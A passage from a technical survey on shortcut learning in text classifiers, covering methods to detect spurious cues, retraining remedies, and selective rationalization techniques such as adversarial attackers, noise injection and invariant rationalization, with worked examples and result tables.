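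Film reviews gave the opposite result. The statistical tests picked out ten patterns in each of two collections, SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all of them lists of words like "excellent" and "awful", with average odds ratios around 5. Thirteen of the twenty matched enough reviews for the editing test, and BERT used none of them: its probabilities changed by 0.26 points on average for SST-2 and 0.67 for IMDB. This doesn't mean that BERT ignores "excellent". It means that BERT reaches the same verdict when a review expresses the same praise in other words, which is what one would want. (Ravuru and Srivastava ran this test on a single training run.)

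On the CivilComments toxicity data, both models used all ten patterns. Six of the patterns contain names of demographic groups, covering six of the eight groups that the dataset's creators annotated, although GPT-4o never saw those annotations. The drops range from 24 to 67 points, but they overstate the effect of each pattern, because the method removes every listed pattern in a comment at once and counts the resulting drop towards each one. When the edits removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer passed the test for BERT.

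The biggest drop came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Most people would consider insults relevant to toxicity, so although the pipeline can show that a model depends on certain words, someone still has to decide whether it should depend on them.

### Retraining on balanced groups

Once a developer has confirmed a pattern, one remedy is deep feature reweighting, which *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) proposes. The idea is that an ordinary classifier has usually learned the real evidence as well as the shortcut, and just weighs them badly. The developer freezes every layer except the last, then refits that one on a small set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't work.

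Building a balanced set normally requires people to label the cue by hand, but Ravuru and Srivastava use the code patterns instead. For negation in MultiNLI, they split the examples into six groups, by whether the cue is present and which of the three labels applies, and take equal numbers from each. In the original sample, 53 percent of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions. In the balanced set a third are, so the word no longer predicts the label.

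They compared this with product of experts, which combines the main model's predictions during training with those of a small model whose only input is which patterns are present. The main model therefore gains little from learning what the patterns already predict. The version in the table also gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. The figures are percentage accuracy on the worst group.

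| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Product of experts, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, BERT | 59.0 | 71.8 | 64.7 |
| CivilComments, RoBERTa | 55.7 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 62.1 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| MultiNLI, RoBERTa | 71.3 | 70.9 | 77.0 |

On CivilComments, refitting the last layer scores slightly higher than the 70.1 percent that Kirichenko reported with hand-labelled groups. On MultiNLI, it has no effect on RoBERTa's performance and makes BERT's much worse. Ravuru and Srivastava suspect that the inference shortcuts are spread too widely over the three labels for refitting a single layer to correct.

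Product of experts also gave the largest gain on HANS, the test set built to expose the word-overlap shortcut. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4 to 65.0 percent and lowered its score on ordinary MultiNLI by about a point. But half of HANS consists of entailed pairs, which BERT gets nearly all right anyway. On the non-entailed half, its accuracy rose from 10 to 55 percent for plain word overlap, from 1 to 19 for copied stretches of the premise, and from 5 to 35 for copied clauses. Chance is 50 percent, so BERT was still following the shortcut much of the time.

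The editing test did not clearly improve the retraining. For BERT on CivilComments, dropping the one pattern that had failed this stricter test raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7 to 71.8 percent, which is less than the variation between training runs. The search for patterns made a larger difference, since a list of the single words most strongly associated with the label, passed through the same statistical tests, gave 68.2 percent. Under product of experts, though, a plain list of single words did better than the *UNMASK* patterns (69.3 against 66.0 percent).

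Group balancing leaves the whole text available to the classifier and changes the weight given to each feature. The classifier can therefore still use the meaning of "never" while relying less on the word as a sign of contradiction, whereas a rationale selector can only keep or drop it. However, balancing gives the reader no rationale and requires a named cue. It also does not fully solve the problem for words that carry meaning. Joshi and colleagues found that a model trained on balanced data still performed unequally with and without a necessary feature such as negation.

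Refitting the last layer is also limited to the features that earlier layers pass on. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer, and that using features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy. A rationale classifier can lose information even earlier, at the selector. If the selector drops the passage about smell, refitting the predictor cannot recover it.

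### Reading rationales and attribution scores

Generating and checking edits takes a good deal of set-up and costs money (about 10 dollars for the MultiNLI run). A developer with a rationale classifier can start by listing the tokens that the selector picks most often for each label. Such a list would have revealed the punctuation mark that Chang and colleagues planted in film reviews.

A full-text classifier doesn't produce a rationale for developers to read, so they use attribution methods, which score each token's influence on a prediction. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) treats a token as a shortcut if it is among the three highest-scoring tokens for the prediction and also among the 5 percent of words most strongly associated with the predicted label. This rule would catch "never", but it would also catch "excellent", because it doesn't test whether a token's meaning matters.

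The scores are also less dependable than they look. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens that determined the label in some of the training texts. On test texts where only the planted tokens gave the label, the resulting models were close to 100 percent accurate, while models trained without the tokens were 50 percent accurate. This confirmed that the models had learned the rule, so an attribution method should rank the planted tokens at the top.

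For BERT, one of the simplest methods identified the planted tokens almost perfectly. It scores each token by the length of the gradient of the output with respect to that token's vector, and between 87 and 100 percent of its top-ranked tokens were planted. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced this to between 34 and 46 percent. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, scored 29 to 59 percent when the empty input was a vector of zeros. With an LSTM, an older type of network, the gradient-length method found only about half of the planted tokens when the shortcut involved two of them. A developer who picks a method by reputation could easily miss a cue that the model depends on completely.

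Real cues are also less predictive of the label than planted ones. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) reports that the attribution scores of planted words in Yelp reviews shrank as the words became less predictive.

### When the user does not suspect the cue

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the spurious cue is. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as spurious only if adding the cue to images of other classes switched more than 85 percent of its predictions to the class trained with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent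 switched.

They then compared explanations from the spurious and normal models. For hand X-rays with a tag, the spurious model's attribution maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 (1 is identical) to the ideal map, which highlights only the tag. For the blur, the similarity was 0.13 to 0.21. So a user could confirm a visible cue from the maps if they looked at an image containing it. But the maps also gave false alarms, since those from normal models, which did not use the tag, had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal.

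Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no usable warning on images without the tag. Their figures are less clear, because for three of the four attribution methods the maps from spurious and normal models were only weakly similar. But a user usually has only one model, with no normal version to compare it with, and could not tell from a somewhat different map that they should look for a hospital tag.

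They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend it for use. Those who had not been warned about possible spurious cues gave the spurious models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made them slightly more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. Among those who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only with concept activation, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. It stayed at 3 with attribution maps.

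*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. In its experiments, a trained classifier could often detect from the explanations alone whether a model depended on an unknown cue, even when the images seemed unrelated to the cue, while people looking at the same explanations often could not. The explanations contain the information, but extracting it takes another model, trained on examples from models that depend on the cue and models that don't.

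*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) presents a test for classifiers that take an image and a text together, and it does not need a person to spot the cue. The test measures how much of each prediction comes from the image, the text and their interaction, and flags inputs whose profile is unusual compared with a reference population. A planted line beginning "Site:" raised the text's share from 41 to 73 percent. The test flagged 73.8 percent of inputs with a text shortcut and no clean inputs. A looser threshold caught 81.0 percent but also flagged 4 to 7 percent of clean inputs. The test pools were small, and the method identifies inputs to examine but not the token responsible. It also needs a reference population in which the shortcut is not already common.

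### Cues nobody proposes and edits that change too much

*UNMASK* can find only cues that GPT-4o proposes and a line of code can express, which rules out most cues of tone, topic and writing style. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) instead searches the training data for frequent word sequences that go with one of the model's predictions, then places each sequence in neutral contexts and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In one example, a model answered "negative" whenever a text contained "because he's". The method recovered every shortcut that the researchers had planted in a reading-comprehension dataset. *DISCO* tests whether a cue is enough to produce the prediction, whereas *UNMASK* tests whether the prediction gets worse without it. Like *UNMASK*, though, *DISCO* requires the cue to be frequent.

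Even rare cues can strongly affect a classifier's predictions. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, inserted actors' names into film reviews so that one name always appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. When the names were in 0.3 percent of the training reviews, the language model GPT-2 lost 33 points of accuracy on test reviews containing the name paired with the opposite sentiment. At 1 percent, it got all such reviews wrong. Even 0.1 percent had a clear effect, but a cue that rare would appear about five times in a sample of 5,000, too few for Fisher's test to detect after correcting for hundreds of comparisons.

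Negation is harder to test than an actor's name, which one can swap for another name without changing the sentiment. In the shop example, replacing "never opens" with "stays shut" also removes "opens", a word that the two sentences shared. One of Ravuru and Srivastava's published edits changed "no one knows this construction style" to "this construction style is unknown", and "neither" to "cannot". The edit removed the listed words but kept the negation, so a model that reacts to "cannot" as it does to the listed words would seem less dependent on negation than it is.

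Errors in the other direction are also possible. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 edited inference pairs had kept their label. The failures were mild, such as "never" becoming "rarely", but a weaker contradiction should get a lower probability. If one edit in ten weakened the contradiction and lowered its probability by 80 points, the average would fall by 8 points, as much as the entire measured effect for negation. The true distortion is probably much smaller, since the audited changes were subtle, but it still makes effects of 7 or 8 points less certain than their p-values suggest.

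*RATE* (2024), developed for models that score chatbot answers, checks for such side effects by having a language model rewrite the edited text to restore the original attribute. If the rewriting had changed nothing else, the scores would return to their original values, but in the experiments they did not. In the shop example, we would ask GPT-4o to put "never" back into "The shop stays shut on Sundays", then compare the classifier's output on the two rewritten versions instead of on the original and the edit.

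## Training a selector that does not invent its own signals

A selector may pick tokens that have no relation to the label in the data, such as full stops. Joint training can cause this even when the dataset has no spurious correlations, because of how the selector and the predictor learn from each other.

### Passing gradients through a mask

A mask of zeros and ones provides no useful gradient for training the selector, because a slight change in the selector's score for "funk" usually leaves the mask, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

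The sampling method that Lei and colleagues used to get around this is called REINFORCE. It adjusts the selector's parameters $\theta$ according to the loss $L(M)$ of each sampled mask $M$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[L(M)] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(M \mid X)\big].$$

The estimate is right on average but very noisy, because a single loss value scores the whole mask. If the selector keeps 15 tokens and the loss is low, the update makes all 15 more likely to be selected, including any that contributed nothing. A review of 150 tokens has $2^{150}$ possible masks, so it takes many samples to work out which tokens mattered.

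Gumbel-softmax gives each token its own feedback. Suppose the selector keeps token $t$ with probability $p_t$. Training draws two random numbers, $g_1$ and $g_0$, from the Gumbel distribution and computes a soft mask value

$$\tilde m_t = \frac{e^{(\log p_t + g_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\log p_t + g_1)/\tau} + e^{(\log (1-p_t) + g_0)/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the values come to 0 or 1. The straight-through version keeps the token if $\tilde m_t$ is above 0.5 and uses the derivative of $\tilde m_t$ in the backward pass.

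Suppose the selector's keep probability for "funk" is 0.6, and the noise is 0.2 for keeping and 1.0 for dropping. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.31 for keeping and 0.08 for dropping, so the selector drops the word. At a temperature of 1, the soft value is 0.40. The backward pass can still estimate how the loss would change if the mask value for "funk" rose, and it adjusts the selector accordingly. The estimate is biased because it extrapolates from a tiny change to a jump from 0 to 1.

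With either method, the selector's feedback depends on how the current predictor uses the tokens. If the predictor has learned a spurious association, the gradient will train the selector to select tokens that fit it.

### How a full stop becomes evidence

In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a beer review that complains that in the smell "stale cereal grains dominate". The basic selector chose only a hyphen from this review, but the predictor still correctly answered "negative". They explain that the selector, which picks tokens more or less at random early in training, may at first happen to pick hyphens in negative reviews. Once the predictor learns this association, the selector gets a lower loss by picking hyphens in negative reviews.

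In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) defined degeneration, in which a selector invents its own signals for the label. Their simplest example is a selector that picks the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one, so the predictor can infer the label from the word's position alone. This rationale is as short as possible and predicts the label perfectly, so neither the prediction loss nor the length penalty discourages it.

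Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show the same thing with a full stop, which was the entire rationale for a positive verdict on a beer's "murky, semi-opaque honey" look. They point out that a token can be independent of the label in the data and still depend on it after selection. Suppose every review contains both full stops and commas, and half the reviews are positive. The presence of a full stop then carries no information about the label. Now let the selector pick a full stop in 60 percent of positive reviews and 40 percent of negative ones, and a comma in the rest. Among the selected rationales,

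$$P(Y{=}1 \mid Z = \text{full stop}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.6.$$

The mutual information between rationale and label has gone from 0 to 0.03 bits. The predictor can use even this weak signal, so training then rewards the selector for making the split sharper. At 95 to 5, the full stop carries 0.71 bits, although the data haven't changed. The information comes from the selector, which takes the whole review as input and can predict the label fairly well.

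MMI can favour such a code over real evidence. In the earlier example with binary variables, the smell passage alone provides 0.53 bits about the score, and adding the closing line raises this to 0.74. A selector that reads both could use three punctuation marks to signal "both favourable", "both unfavourable" and "mixed". One token would convey all 0.74 bits, with a lower length penalty than either passage.

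The relative learning rates of the two modules also matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues varied them in the basic model and got the best rationales when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's. A slower predictor has less time to fit the selector's early random choices. However, tuning two rates is laborious, and it gets harder in methods with more modules.

### A predictor trained on random fragments

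Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor learns from signals of this kind. They trained a selector without the accuracy objective, using only the penalties for length and scatter, so it picked 10 percent of each beer review more or less at random. A predictor trained to classify smell from these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training data, close to that of a classifier trained on the full reviews.

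The fragments probably did not contain enough sentiment to be classified reliably, since the full-text classifier got only about 58 percent of them right. The predictor trained on fragments also did poorly on validation data, so most of what it had learned was specific to the training set.

The experiment shows that a predictor can fit the training labels almost perfectly without real evidence, which matters because the selector learns from training loss. It does not show the whole feedback loop, because this selector got no feedback from the predictor. With about 30,000 training reviews, the predictor may also have memorised fragments. The 58 percent may slightly understate the sentiment in the fragments, because the full-text classifier had never been trained on text with nine tenths missing.

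### Training an attacker to find the code

Liu and colleagues propose adding a second selector, the attacker, trained to pick tokens that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review. The attack is harder if the predictor relies on real praise, because a negative review may contain none.

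With $q$ for the predictor, $Z$ for the ordinary rationale, $Z_A$ for the attacker's selection and CE for cross-entropy, the objectives for two classes are

$$\text{attacker:}\quad \min\ \mathrm{CE}\big(1-Y,\ q(Z_A)\big),$$

$$\text{selector and predictor:}\quad \min\ \mathrm{CE}\big(Y,\ q(Z)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big((\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\ q(Z_A)\big).$$

The last term updates only the predictor, training it to give each label a probability of one half on whatever the attacker has found. Training alternates between the two lines.

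An obvious worry is that a negative review may contain some real praise, which the attacker will find and the predictor will then learn to ignore. Liu and colleagues answer with a calculation. Suppose a favourable phrase appears in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews, where the selector picks it, and a share $P_2$ of negative ones, where the attacker does. The loss is lowest when the predictor gives the positive label a probability of

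$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}.$$

This is 0.9 if the phrase is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and never below 0.75 if the phrase is equally common or more common in positive reviews. So the predictor still classifies real praise correctly.

The full stop appears in practically every review, so in the same formula $P_1 = P_2$, and the predictor would still call it positive with a probability of 0.75. The selector could still use the full stop as a code, but the loss on positive reviews would be 0.42 bits instead of zero, compared with 0.15 bits for the favourable phrase. On this account, the attacker works by making the loss from real evidence lower than the loss from the code.

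In practice the attacks became much less successful than the formula implies. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against the basic model without the neutral term, it succeeded at a very high rate on all three beer aspects. With the neutral term, the rate fell to around 50 percent, about what random answers would give. (A high rate does not by itself prove that there is a code, since an attacker can also succeed by finding a sincere complaint in a positive review.)

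Adding the attacker to the basic model also improved the rationales. Rationales are usually measured by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected tokens that people had marked) with recall (the share of marked tokens that the selector picked). F1 rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine beer settings and by 4.6 to 13.6 points on the three hotel aspects.

These tests measure the quality of rationales on reviews from the same sources as the training data, not accuracy under shift. Liu and colleagues also used the filtered beer reviews, in which the aspects are much less correlated, to study signals that the selector creates. Where a good palate nearly always accompanies a good smell, the attacker would find few reviews in which the palate passage suggests the wrong label, and would do little to stop the selector from picking that passage.

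### Earlier repairs

If the selector passes the label in code, the real evidence stays behind in the unselected text. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third player, a second predictor that reads only the tokens the selector left out. The selector's objective gains the term

$$\max\{L_p - L_c + h,\ 0\},$$

where $L_p$ is the ordinary predictor's loss, $L_c$ is the loss of the predictor that reads the leftovers, and $h$ is a margin. The term is zero only if the leftovers are worse than the rationale by at least $h$, so the selector has to move the evidence into the rationale.

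They tested this on a selector that was especially prone to degeneration because it also received the label predicted by a full-text classifier. With 10 percent of the text selected, adding the third player raised this selector's precision on the look of beers from 68.4 to 85.7 percent. The ordinary selector, which did not receive the label, improved only from 86.1 to 86.5 percent.

A harder test used only the sentences about look, with rationales of about eight words. A predictor that read the words the label-aware selector left out was right 85.8 percent of the time without the new term and 73.6 percent with it. The lower figure is still far above chance, so a good deal of evidence remained outside the rationale, although eight words may be too few to hold all of it.

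Liu, Wang and colleagues instead use one encoder for both the selector and the predictor, with a separate output layer for each. The encoder has to process full reviews for the selector, so the predictor can't specialise in hyphens as easily. They prove that at the optimum such a predictor gives the same output for every rationale of uninformative tokens, but the proof assumes a model that fits the data distribution perfectly. In their experiments, with rationales about as long as the human ones, sharing the encoder raised F1 from 72.3 to 82.8 for look, from 58.1 to 73.4 for smell and from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate.

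Other methods use a module that reads the full text to guide training. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains the predictor so that its internal features and outputs on rationales resemble those on full texts. *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) guides the selector as well. Its full-text module assigns a weight to each token, with random noise added, and the selector learns to imitate these weights early in training. Later, training puts more emphasis on matching the predictor's output to the full-text prediction. The drawback under distribution shift is that a full-text module that relies on spurious tokens will steer the selector towards them.

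Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, make codes unreliable by replacing some of the words in the rationale with random ones during training, before the predictor receives it. The replaced words are mostly those with a low TF-IDF score, meaning words that are rare in the given text or common in all texts. A code built from such words is often corrupted, while a word like "mind-numbingly" usually reaches the predictor unchanged.

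On film reviews, the benefit of noise depended on the strength of the selector. With a BERT selector whose weights stayed fixed, noise raised F1 only from 30.0 to 30.5. When training could adjust the BERT weights, noise raised F1 from 27.6 to 33.3. The more capable selector was therefore worse than the fixed one until noise made its codes useless. With the trainable selector, noise also raised accuracy from 82.4 to 87.9 percent under a mild domain shift, since the test reviews came from a different collection than the training reviews. This gain is uncertain because accuracy without noise varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, noise improved the rationales but lowered accuracy from 82.1 to 78.2 percent.

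Storek and colleagues also noticed that their selector sometimes skipped common words such as "film" that belonged in the rationale. The word "not" is just as common, so the method could plausibly discourage the selector from choosing negations too.

Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods using the same type of network, with about 10 percent of the text selected. The table gives F1 scores.

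| Method | Beer: look | Beer: smell | Beer: palate | Hotel: location | Hotel: service | Hotel: cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| Noise injection | 56.2 | 59.8 | 46.2 | 49.2 | 44.0 | 37.2 |
| Shared encoder | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| Basic model and attacker | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| Shared encoder and attacker | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |

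The attacker improves the score in every column, but differences of a point or less mean little because each figure comes from a single training run. Noise injection made the palate score much worse. These networks are GRUs, which are older and smaller than BERT. With BERT, the shared encoder scored only 26.4, 34.8 and 30.9 on the three beer aspects, and adding the attacker raised these scores to 33.6, 40.5 and 33.3. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also reports that degeneration is more severe with pretrained models. A developer who switches to a stronger language model should therefore expect to inspect the rationales more closely.

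### When the selector starts out with a code

In a more demanding test, Liu, Wang and colleagues taught the selector to signal the label before joint training began. They trained it to keep or drop the first token depending on the label, until this choice matched the label about 71 percent of the time. After joint training on the palate aspect, the basic model had an F1 score of 10.8, and the model with a shared encoder had a score of 58.1.

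Hu and Yu ran a similar test and got a very different result. At a comparable setting, the shared encoder's F1 for palate was 0.4, while their guided model scored 50.4. With a slightly stronger initial code, the guided model's score also collapsed, to 1.1. The two teams may have set up the code differently, but the shared encoder is hard to rely on as a repair when its F1 was 58.1 in one team's test and 0.4 in the other's.

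These failures were not visible in the accuracy figures. The shared encoder with an F1 of 0.4 classified 86.9 percent of the reviews correctly, and the guided model that collapsed classified 82.6 percent correctly.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that the problem is more basic. A selector could contain an ordinary full-text classifier and keep the first word of the text when that classifier predicts positive, or the first two when it predicts negative. The predictor would then recover the label from the number of words and match the hidden classifier's accuracy, although the rationale would explain nothing about the prediction.

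The third player does not rule this out. The selector can include all the real evidence in the rationale, leaving the unselected text uninformative, while the predictor still uses only the first one or two words. The rationale then looks better to a person but still does not explain the prediction. A selector could also signal its predicted label by choosing the three most positive or most negative words, which nobody looking at the rationale would find suspicious.

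An attacker might find the first-word code, because it can keep one word of a negative review as easily as the selector can keep two. But Liu and colleagues base their guarantee on an attacker that can learn any selection, and they did not test it on a code hidden among real evidence.

Zheng and colleagues also tested two basic models that had none of the repairs. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms and kept the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5 percent of these cases for one model and 22.6 percent for the other. In the less stable model, over 70 percent of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who had seen ten of a model's selections could not predict how the rationale would change; they answered 45 of 80 questions correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing.

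The selector may have been choosing among equally good words, so instability of this kind doesn't prove that it was passing a code. The argument about hidden classifiers shows that degeneration is still possible after a repair, but not how often training produces it. A developer can check for a code by deleting the apparent evidence from the rationale, keeping the remaining tokens in place, and seeing whether the prediction stays the same.

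### Keeping the classifier away from the selector's choices

A selector can signal the label through its choice of tokens only if the predictor learns to decode that choice. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021) therefore trains the predictor first, on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed, and only then trains the selector against it. The predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, but it has to handle any subset of the input, and the number of subsets doubles with each added token.

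*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but changes what replaces the unselected parts. Most methods fill the gaps with zeros, so the predictor can detect exactly where they are and the selector can use their pattern as a code. *Hide&Seek* instead fills each gap with a random value of the same feature from elsewhere in the data. It performed well on synthetic data, credit records, digit images and gene data. Text would be harder, because a random word in a sentence is usually easy to spot.

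Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use a single model for everything. It reads the full text and outputs both a label and, for each class, a mask with values between 0 and 1. Training then creates two altered versions of the text. In one, the tokens outside the mask fade towards a blank embedding, and in the other the tokens inside it do. Both go back through the same model, and the masks improve if the first version still yields the right label and the second does not:

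$$\mathrm{CE}\big(q(x^c), Y\big) + \max\{q_c(\bar x^c) - \alpha,\ 0\}.$$

Here $x^c$ is the text with the evidence for class $c$ kept, $\bar x^c$ is the text with it removed, and $q_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$. The constant $\alpha$ is a small probability below which there is no further penalty. Because the masks are continuous, the method needs no sampling or approximate gradients.

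The main change is that the classifier learns only from unaltered texts. The altered versions are used only to train the masks, so the classifier is not trained to label fragments or to treat a selected full stop as a signal for a particular label. Brinner and Zarrieß expect no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary classifier, and they report closer agreement with human rationales than earlier methods achieved on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology.

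This design gives up the guarantee that unselected tokens cannot affect the prediction. The classifier predicts the label from the full text, and the mask is an estimate of which parts mattered. If the closing line of a beer review sways the classifier, it will still do so when the mask selects only the smell passage. Better rationales from this design therefore cannot by themselves make the classifier more accurate when the data change.

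## Using several training environments to rule out unstable tokens

None of these repairs deals with a passage that actually predicts the label in the training data. In the beer example with binary variables, the smell passage ($X_1$) and the closing line ($X_2$) each agree with the smell score in 90 percent of reviews, so the MMI criterion can't separate them. Chang and colleagues' method, invariant rationalization, also uses information about which environment each training review comes from. It penalises a rationale if its relation to the label differs between environments.

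### What a second environment reveals

Take the earlier example as the first environment, and let the second be a brand whose beers smell better, so that 60 percent of its reviews have a favourable smell passage instead of 50. Nothing else changes. The score still agrees with the smell passage in 90 percent of reviews, and the closing line still agrees with the score in 90 percent. The share of positive scores rises from 0.5 to $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, and Bayes' rule gives

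$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X_2{=}1) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.58}{0.9 \times 0.58 + 0.1 \times 0.42} \approx 0.926.$$

The probability that a review with an unfavourable closing line has a negative score has fallen from 0.9 in the first environment to 0.867. Reviewers write closing lines exactly as before, but the probability has changed because more of the scores are positive. For the smell passage, both probabilities are still 0.9.

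The new criterion keeps the MMI objective and adds the constraint that the environment must provide no further information about the label once the rationale is known.

$$\max_{M} I(Y;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Y \perp E \mid Z.$$

Here $E$ is the environment and $\perp$ means "is independent of". To turn the constraint into something a network can estimate, write the information that $E$ adds as a difference of two entropies:

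$$I(Y;E \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid Z,E) \ge 0.$$

The difference is zero exactly when $Y$ and $E$ are independent given $Z$, so the constraint is the same as $H(Y \mid Z,E) = H(Y \mid Z)$.

In the example, with equal numbers of reviews from both brands, the difference for the closing line is only 0.0017 bits. A developer would need about 1,000 favourable closing lines from each brand for 0.926 and 0.9 to be two standard errors apart.

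The small shift also exposes $X_2$ only if the selector picks it without $X_1$, although Chang and colleagues describe the shift as enough. If the selector picks both, $P(Y \mid X_1, X_2)$ is the same for the two brands, because $X_1$ accounts for everything that changed, so the pair satisfies the constraint. The pair is also more informative than $X_1$ alone, which makes it the better choice under the criterion whenever the rationale has room for both passages. The resulting classifier scores 50 percent on the flipped test set.

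$X_2$ drops out of the pair only if its own reliability differs between the environments. Suppose it agrees with the score in 90 percent of cases in one environment and 70 percent in the other. Adding it to $X_1$ then lowers the pooled loss by 0.105 bits and creates a gap of 0.022 bits between the two entropies. A penalty on that gap needs about five times the weight of the prediction loss before leaving $X_2$ out becomes the better choice.

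### One selector and two predictors

Invariant rationalization estimates the two entropies with two predictors. Both receive the rationale. One of them also receives the environment as an input, and the other doesn't. Each minimises its own cross-entropy loss, which gives $\mathcal{L}_e$ for the predictor with the environment and $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the one without. The selector minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i + \lambda\, h(\mathcal{L}_i - \mathcal{L}_e),$$

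where $h$ is an increasing function such as $h(t) = t$ or $h(t) = \max(t, 0)$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. (The usual penalties for length and scatter come on top.)

If the selector picks the closing line, the predictor that receives the environment label can learn to give that line more weight for one brand than for the other. Its loss then falls below the other predictor's, and the training objective penalises the selector for the difference. If the selector picks the smell passage, the label doesn't improve the prediction, and the penalty disappears. Training alternates between updating the predictors and updating the selector. Afterwards, the developer discards the predictor that uses the label, so new texts need no environment label.

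The losses equal the entropies only if both predictors are flexible enough and well trained. If the predictor behind $\mathcal{L}_e$ is poorly trained, its loss hides the gap between the entropies, and the selector can then keep an unstable token without a penalty.

### The worst-case theorem

Chang and colleagues prove that the invariant rationale is the safest choice when nothing is known about the test environment. They imagine an adversary who sets the test distributions: $\pi_1$ for $X_1$, $\pi_2$ for $X_2$ given $X_1$ and the label, and $\pi_3$ for the palate passage $X_3$ given the other two. The theorem states that $Z = X_1$ solves

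$$\min_{Z}\ \max_{\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(Z;\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3),$$

where $Z$ can be any subset of the three passages. It needs these assumptions:

- $X_1$ influences the label, the label influences $X_2$, and $X_3$ has no direct link to the label.
- $P(Y \mid X_1)$ is the same in every environment, including the test environment.
- The text divides into these three variables, and the selector takes or leaves each one whole.
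- The training data are sufficient.
- The predictor does not receive the environment.
- The predictor can represent the true probabilities.
- Training reaches the global optimum.

The adversary can always make $X_2$ and $X_3$ pure noise. Only $X_1$ is then informative about the label, so no rationale can have a loss below $H(Y \mid X_1)$. A predictor that uses $X_1$ alone reaches exactly that loss, whatever the adversary does with the other passages, so no other rationale has a lower worst-case loss.

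In the example, $X_1$ alone has a loss of 0.47 bits in any test environment. The pair has a loss of 0.26 bits if the correlation stays as it was in training, and 1.54 bits if the closing line always indicates the wrong label. Using $X_1$ alone, as the theorem recommends, therefore suits a developer who fears a reversal, but it adds 0.21 bits of loss if the correlation holds.

The theorem is about which rationale is best and doesn't guarantee that training on two or three environments will find it. The assumption about $P(Y \mid X_1)$ is also strong for text. If one website's users rate more harshly than another's, the same words about smell go with different scores.

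### Injected punctuation in film reviews

In the punctuation experiment described earlier, the two halves of the training data served as environments, because the inserted mark matched the label more often in one half than in the other. (An early version of the article misprints the rule for inserting the mark, so that a comma is equally likely for both labels and would be useless as a cue. The published conference version has it right.)

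| Classifier | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Reviews with the mark in the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector trained with MMI | 78.90% | 72.25% | 78.24% |
| Invariant rationalization | 86.65% | 87.05% | 0% |
| Full-text classifier | 82.90% | 78.00% | 100% |

The invariant selector never picked the mark, and its accuracy did not fall when the relation reversed. It also beat the full-text classifier by 9 points, making this one of the clearest cases where a better rationale came with better accuracy under a correlation shift. But Chang and colleagues did not train a full-text classifier with an invariance penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from selecting tokens and how much from using several training environments.

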